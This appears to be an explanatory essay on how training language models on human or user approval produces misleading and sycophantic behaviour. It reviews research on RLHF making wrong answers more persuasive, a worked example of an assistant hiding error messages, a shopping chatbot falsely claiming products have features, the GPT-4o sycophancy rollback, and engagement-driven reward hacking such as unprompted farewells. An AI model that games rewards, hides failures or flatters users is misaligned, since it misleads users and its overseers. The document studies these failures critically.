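Correctness barely improved in any of the runs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behaviour, gives the change for the Chatbot Arena run as −1.8 points. The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how much more convincing the errors became. In the first run, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

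The evaluators were still careful when judging the trained model's work. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible. It also argued for one answer throughout, while the earlier model sometimes began by defending answer A and finished by defending B. The trained model's faulty programs had more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find because the program was clearly laid out.

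Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, otherwise using the same method. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's approval of wrong outputs grew much less than it had under the faulty rewards, so whether optimisation makes errors persuasive depends on what is rewarded. The programming comparison is cleaner because the only change was that the reward used all the tests instead of the two easiest. In the question-answering task, the correctness reward ignored the argument, so it removed the incentive to be persuasive as well as adding one to be right. Evaluators often found the resulting explanations so weak that they marked themselves unsure.

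### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious flaws in the question-answering runs, which cast doubt on how much of this was ordinary RLHF. During training, the reward models never received the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The model being trained was given only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. GPT-4o, used as a check, classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The chatbot could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

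Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. To fit the longer texts, they switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering. Training against a Chatbot Arena reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the reward hacking seems to have also depended on the model or prompts.

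They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 72% model's errors are more persuasive than those it made before training. They also did not rerun the other two versions. In the programming run, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. That run is still stronger evidence than the question-answering runs, because its reward depended on whether the program worked.

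According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considers the limited information a deliberate design choice, because real evaluation is often limited in the same way. Much human rating is limited this way, but Wen's paper did not mention the restriction, and its own evaluators had the passage. The question-answering runs are best read as evidence of what happens when a reward cannot depend on the truth. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, but they doubt that these experiments show how often it happens with annotator feedback.

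### When failures are out of sight

A reward model that isn't given the passage is an extreme case of partial observability, in which whoever gives the feedback sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns under partial observability.

Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the user, and $O(s)$ the part that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what might have happened and judges by the expected value under that belief:

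$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

If raters use these apparent values to choose between outcomes by the Bradley-Terry formula, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Training therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the policy's average apparent value, instead of $J$, its average true value.

In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages, while the rater sees only the log. The installation works half the time, and success is worth 6 to the user. A failure with an error message is worth −3, and a hidden failure −4, because the user does not know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A rater who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the job, so the rater values an empty log at −1.

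| Assistant's policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide errors. The incentive would disappear only if the rater suspected that more than 75% of empty logs hid a failure. If a hidden failure looks exactly like success, as with a false booking confirmation, the assistant gets the same reward for hiding the failure as for avoiding it.

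Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the reverse. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both its average $E^+$ and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher than a reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if both its average $E^-$ and its $J$ are lower than the reference policy's, which means it gives up true value to make its work visible. An example is a doctoral student who uses a whole hour with a supervisor to go through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

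They prove that at least one of these must occur when the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy is not the best-looking. The best-looking policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its average value of $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ is higher. This average equals $E^+ - E^-$, so the best-looking policy must have a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. A higher $E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

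A developer who knew exactly what raters see and believe could try to correct for it. In three of four small tests, this correction found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had failed. But the ratings lack some of the information needed. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings give only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that greatly overvalues suppression could fit every rating perfectly, no matter how many were collected.

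The theory also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on how the AI describes it. This is optimistic for a chatbot, because the rater often has only the chatbot's own description.

### Rating after the outcome

If raters cannot tell how advice will turn out, one remedy is to ask them to rate it after they know the outcome. But waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice is hard to justify. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

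They tested it on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer wants a product with a particular feature and has three options. The chatbot sees a table of each product's features and price, with some entries unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. Training then goes as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores and, in each, buys one of the three products or nothing.
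2. A world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences, supplies the outcome. With *partial hindsight* the customer learns about the product they bought, such as whether it has the feature they needed. With *oracle hindsight* they get the full information.
3. Only then does the customer say which store gave better service.
4. These preferences train the chatbot, either through a reward model and proximal policy optimisation or directly, without a separate reward model.

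The comparison condition leaves out the second step, so the customer rates only the conversation. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the rater and the world model. Strictly speaking, both conditions are therefore RLAIF, although the paper calls the comparison RLHF.

The reasoning behind the method is that a rater's forecast depends on the conversation. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind afterwards and $U(s,z)$ the benefit they can expect if the world is really in state $s$. The two kinds of rating aim at different averages:

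$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

In the first, $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the customer's belief about the world, which the chatbot can make more optimistic. In the second, $P_W$ comes from the world model, and the developer can keep the chatbot's replies out of that model's prompt. The conversation still affects what the customer decides to buy, but not whether the television has the right screen.

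The researchers measured satisfaction on a five-point scale and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. Real benefit was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two televisions have the right resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores about 0.77.

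When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate ratings using proximal policy optimisation, its satisfaction score reached 0.97 while real benefit fell to −0.71. At least 71% of its simulated customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. When it learned from partial-hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and real benefit was 0.18. The restaurant and course advisers showed the same pattern.

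The main objection to Wen's question-answering runs does not apply to these results, because this chatbot had the product table and could have told the truth. A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured what chatbots trained on immediate satisfaction claimed about the cheapest product. Before training, Llama-3-8B said that the product had the desired feature in 87.5% of cases where it did, 20.9% where the table did not specify, and 11.8% where it lacked the feature. After training, the figures were 97.8%, 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become much more confused about them.

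### The study with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each person had a shopping task with a fixed requirement, chose questions about features or prices from a menu, and read replies the chatbot had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

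| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by first ratings alone would have found almost no difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings people gave did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

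This is good evidence that simulated ratings can produce a chatbot that serves real people better, at least when a purchase either meets a stated requirement or doesn't. But the shopping was imaginary and took about five minutes. Training with hindsight also reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a test of how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 68.5%, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the one trained with hindsight 66.7%.

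### Outcomes that are wrong, slow or invisible

A world model sometimes predicts the wrong outcome, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. They tested this by using the small chatbot's own underlying model as the world model. Real benefit was 0.12 with this model, compared with 0.18 with the much larger world model and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

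Collecting ratings after simulated outcomes addresses the problem of raters being persuaded by wrong answers, but the simulated outcomes can themselves be wrong. If a world model wrongly predicts that a herbal supplement cures insomnia, simulated users who take it will sleep well, and training will teach the chatbot to recommend it. The shopping test was also easy, because a table of features largely settles whether a product is suitable, and no such table exists for someone deciding whether to leave a job.

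Slow harm is a matter of how far ahead the simulation runs. The theory discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, and if $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, a simulation of $N$ steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

The share of the total weight that falls after the simulation ends is $\gamma^{N+1}$. With daily steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a 30-day simulation leaves out about 4%. For someone who cares more about the future, with $\gamma = 0.99$, it leaves out 73%. A longer simulation closes this gap in theory, but only if the later predictions are still accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complicated chains of events.

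Some harm never appears in the outcome that a customer sees. In one reported failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the \$950 one did. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. Partial observability remains a problem after the purchase, because the customer still doesn't see what the other model offered. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper option, but in most real decisions nobody can show a person how every alternative would have turned out.

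Emotional harm is even harder to measure this way. The paper defines benefit by the state of the world and what the user does, so a user who becomes less confident in their own judgement, but keeps the same job and buys the same things, counts as having lost nothing. A developer could add the user's feelings to the outcome, but the world model would then have to predict them from the conversation, including the chatbot's replies. Excluding those replies was what protected against manipulation. A warm and flattering conversation might lead the world model to predict a happy user, just as it leads a human rater to give a high score. The simulated people may also be unrealistic.

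Even a perfect simulation would end with a rating from someone the chatbot had influenced. A disappointed shopper can see that the television has the wrong screen, but a user who has come to depend on a chatbot's reassurance may still rate it highly after months of receiving it.

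## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most public information about the cause comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer account published on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

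### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them as geniuses. One of them jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to change but affect behaviour less than further training does. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

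The flattery got most of the attention, but OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. Much of this falls outside the narrow definition of sycophancy as endorsing a false belief, so a test built from factual questions would miss it. For example, a chatbot can make someone angrier with their sister even when that person has every fact right.

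The version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Staff called it GG, and called the withdrawn version HH. GG had been released in late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included GG. The company kept GG rather than going back further because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

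### The cause OpenAI gave

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

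Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect when combined. Suppose the combined reward scores correcting replies 0.2 higher than agreeing ones, and three changes each move that gap by 0.1 in favour of agreement. Suppose also that the model agrees with false claims 30% of the time before optimisation, and is optimised at strength 10. The idealised formula from Shapira and colleagues' amplification proof then gives 5% agreement with none of the changes, 14% with one, and 54% with all three. A team that tried the changes one at a time, without measuring sycophancy, would probably not have noticed the increase.

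The numbers are invented. Of the changes that OpenAI names, only the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data clearly changed the reward. Memory would instead act through the text of the conversation. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It published no reward weights and no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they give no measurements either. The explanation is plausible, and Meta has measured a trade-off between user approval and helpfulness in its own training on heart reactions. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the shift in GPT-4o came from the thumbs data.

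GG was sycophantic before OpenAI added the new signal, which is a reason to doubt that the signal was the whole cause. Earlier versions may have learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in some other way. In its first post, OpenAI described such user signals as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and blamed the April problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Approval in training and again in testing

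Before a release, OpenAI puts a candidate model through several checks. The April update did well on all but one of them.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | High enough to go forward |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in use | Some said it felt slightly off |
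| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |

None of these checks specifically tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. A sycophancy test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

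The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for a while, so the disagreement may be over whether anyone raised it formally about this version. Either way, the company had to weigh a subjective objection against good test results. It launched the update because the users who tried the model had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

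Thumbs-up data therefore helped train the model and then, together with preferences and usage, helped OpenAI decide whether to release it. The release check can catch behavior that the reward encourages but real people dislike. It is much less likely to catch flattery, because users approve of it at both stages.

The A/B test was also a form of optimisation. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and the company tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety with users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing a version this way is best-of-N selection applied to whole chatbots, and it would have favoured an agreeable version even if OpenAI had trained none of them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

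People liked HH in the test and hated it a few days later, probably for two reasons. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Also, a person who hears that their idea is brilliant cannot tell from one conversation that the chatbot says this to everybody. Once the model was public, people could compare replies.

Averages can also hide what happens to small groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test of 100,000 people, that would be about 70. If a new model encouraged their delusions, some of them might well press thumbs-up, and even if all 70 pressed thumbs-down, the overall result would barely change.

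People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states filed separate lawsuits in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many competing products lack (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The published record of the April update supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI had made daily and weekly return rates an important measure of success and released the version that did well on them over its own experts' objections. This could have happened without anyone asking for flattery. A company spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly true, but return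 visits don't distinguish people who find the chatbot useful from people who have become dependent on it.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised an optional early-testing phase, fuller notes on small updates, a choice of default personalities, and feedback methods that heavily weight long-term satisfaction. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) that week saw no easy fix for sycophancy, and research suggested that fully solving it would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

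OpenAI published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It had graded replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early A/B tests, the fast model's rate of sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users. The method had also changed, because the A/B tests now counted sycophantic replies instead of relying on whether people liked them.

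Some of the improvement could be reward hacking, since OpenAI trained the model on the same sort of grade it reported. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that training against a bad behaviour teaches a model to hide it from people. The writer still considers subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term. Checking the sycophancy grader against human judgments would help to show how much of the improvement is real. OpenAI ran such a check on its factual-error grader, which agreed with people 75% of the time, but reported none for the sycophancy grader.

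A fixed set of messages also cannot show what happens as a conversation goes on. That same August, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, cites legal filings alleging that the GPT-5 system card revealed woefully inadequate testing for the behaviours that could lead to such deaths.

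OpenAI no longer includes a sycophancy score in the safety results for ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, has none, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August. OpenAI may well still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't use these documents to check whether it has returned. Both documents instead report tests in which the chatbot has long conversations with deliberately difficult simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy.

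The August 2026 release is also relevant to OpenAI's promise to block launches. In the simulated self-harm conversations, 90.1% of the replies from GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the June version of its predecessor, so replies that broke policy were about three times as common. OpenAI judged the drop statistically significant but released the model anyway, because it had found no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments. This is uncomfortably similar to April 2025, when OpenAI also gave good online results more weight than a warning. But this time the online experiments measured undesirable replies rather than user satisfaction, and the score was still higher than the May version's 85.2%. OpenAI also published the drop and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results, which is consistent with its promise to explain the limitations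 of small updates.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe another method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They observe that most safety tests cover too little, do not represent real use and are generally recognisable as tests. They instead take a past conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and grade that reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to forecast that replies breaking the mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. The method might have caught the flattery in April 2025 if someone had told the grader to look for it. It would not have shown how users respond to flattery over the following days, because it generates only one reply per conversation.

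### Clinicians as raters

For sensitive conversations, OpenAI consulted clinicians, whose judgement of a reply does not depend on enjoying it. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to an update of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, and others rated the safety of replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations, and used them to train the model and measure its progress.

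In one published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things they get from people, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A lonely user might prefer a warmer answer, and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could easily discourage this one.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 |
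|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated scores make the update look better than the clinicians' ratings do. The two columns have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also explains that the company built the automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August scores were therefore bound to be low, and almost any retraining might have raised them somewhat. The clinicians' figures are probably the better guide, although clinicians from the same network had helped define what a good reply was.

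Clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies, about as often as the contractors who rated InstructGPT. Professional training evidently does not lead clinicians to a single right answer to a person in distress. It does lead them to judge whether a reply is good care rather than whether the user will like it, but like other annotators, they rated text without learning what happened to the person afterwards.

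### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

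OpenAI kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so this figure probably understates the demand. Business customers could use it in their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

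The people who asked for GPT-4o back had used it for months and could compare it with its replacement, so their approval was not the quick kind that misled OpenAI in April. Some had practical reasons, such as creative work. Others had become attached to it, which its training may have encouraged. A measure of long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI had promised to weight heavily, would count both groups in GPT-4o's favour. A written rule can avoid counting attachment as a success. For example, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

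## Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published a test of training a chatbot on user feedback, which OpenAI has not done for its thumbs-based reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract heart reactions and compared them on real users. A user gives a heart by pressing and holding a reply and choosing the emoji. About one reply in a thousand gets one.

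### Why Meta chose hearts

The researchers wanted a signal that was clearly positive, common enough to learn from and related to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting, and controlled for factors such as how many prompts the person sent on the first day. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

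This is weak evidence that winning more hearts makes people more satisfied. Someone who likes a chatbot on the first day will probably give more hearts and also come back, even if the replies that win hearts don't make them more likely to return. Ten points is also a hundred times the overall rate of hearts, so the regression is of little use for estimating the effect of a small increase.

### From hearts to a reward

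The researchers collected a million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label for whether the user had given a heart. They overrepresented hearts so that 10% of the examples had one. They then trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to estimate the probability that a user would give a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time.

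This classifier also predicted how users would react to new models. It scored the replies of ten earlier chatbot versions to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it to screen new models before release, alongside other checks. But Meta had not directly optimised any of those ten versions for hearts, so the test does not show how well the scores predict users' reactions once a chatbot has learned to exploit the classifier.

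Hearts come from separate conversations, not from pairs of replies to the same message, so a classifier can do well partly by recognising cheerful users instead of good replies. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and trained a reward model on those. It was only 3% less accurate at ranking replies than a model trained on intact pairs. This suggests that the lack of pairs does little harm, but it doesn't rule out the problem with cheerful users, because every conversation in the Anthropic data was equally likely to supply a good or a bad example, whereas real hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation.

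The chatbot was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It wrote four replies to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the selected replies, with the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty. The three reward models, each with its own set of prompts, were the heart classifier, a helpfulness model trained on annotators' comparisons, and a safety model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version; only the weight on hearts varied.

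| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies, and more than 99.8% of the aggressive version's replies still got none.

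The larger increase is clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval, 0.7% to 19%, is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may give several hearts. Meta reported no retention results from this test. If the relationship in the earlier regression were causal, the aggressive version's extra hearts would raise the odds of a user staying by about 0.02%.

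Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward score don't mean much, but the Bradley-Terry formula can roughly convert score gaps into preference rates. The gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

### Why the chatbot said goodbye

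The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it answered every message with a farewell. Even the moderate version replied to one user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

Users often give a heart as a closing gesture, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The classifier learned that farewells and hearts go together, but it could not learn that the conversation had already ended happily. Optimisation then made farewells more common, as the covariance theorem from Shapira and colleagues predicts. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because a question keeps a conversation open.

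The goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. Even if each extra reply containing "bye" earned hearts at twice the usual rate, the additional two points of such replies would add about 0.002 points to the heart rate, or 7% of the increase. Closing lines without the word "bye" may have added more, but the most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed.

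It is also unclear whether the goodbyes count as feedback gaming. Meta trained the chatbot against the classifier rather than live users, so a farewell only had to raise the predicted chance of a heart. Saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish looks more like a trick that works on the classifier than one that works on people.

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. A warm tone is much of what people want from such conversations. Users had also given the most hearts in these conversations before, so the classifier had more examples to learn from. Hearts show which replies users like, but not whether those replies help them. In one published example, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline's reply ends by asking what is on their mind. The higher-scoring reply drops that question, adds that tough times are temporary, and offers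 a list of resources.

The reward also penalised proper refusals. People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just turned down their request, so the classifier scored such refusals low. Filtering the training data with a simple safety classifier made little difference, so the researchers left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem. Safety violations still rose by more than a point in both heart-trained versions.

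### What Meta did not measure

Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot had become more sycophantic or manipulative, or whether its users were better off. There is some reason to suspect sycophancy, because the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the heart reward would do little to discourage warm but false answers. The helpfulness reward may have discouraged them, but its influence shrank as the weight on hearts grew. The classifier's input also included the conversation history, so training could in principle have produced different behaviour for users who seemed lonely or distressed. The published results are separated by type of conversation, but not by type of user.

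Welfare is harder to measure than heart reactions, but it can be measured, at least for practical tasks. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) tested a feature meant to make people think about their own thinking while they wrote with an AI. The researchers compared the quality of people's essays rather than relying on whether they liked the feature. They did this for one task with the feature and a later task without it. In both tasks, human raters' scores favoured the group that had used the feature. A comparable test for relationship support would have to follow people for weeks.

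### Rewards for longer conversations

Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, had trained on user behaviour two years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no explicit ratings. In its simplest form, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation stopped there. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one. Chai trained a small reward model to predict these labels and showed users the highest-scoring of four drafts, without changing the chatbot's own weights.

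The company tested three such reward models for 30 days on separate groups of at least 10,000 new users. The table gives changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that increased conversation length the most had the smallest effect on retention, so conversation length is a doubtful measure even of the company's own commercial aim. Irvine and colleagues reported only measures of engagement, so readers can't tell from their results what the chatbots said to keep people talking, or whether those people were glad they had stayed.

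Chai counted the last reply of every conversation as a failure, so a farewell that scored well at Meta would have scored badly at Chai. Chai's labels create an incentive to keep users from leaving, as one would expect behind the manipulative farewells of some companion apps.

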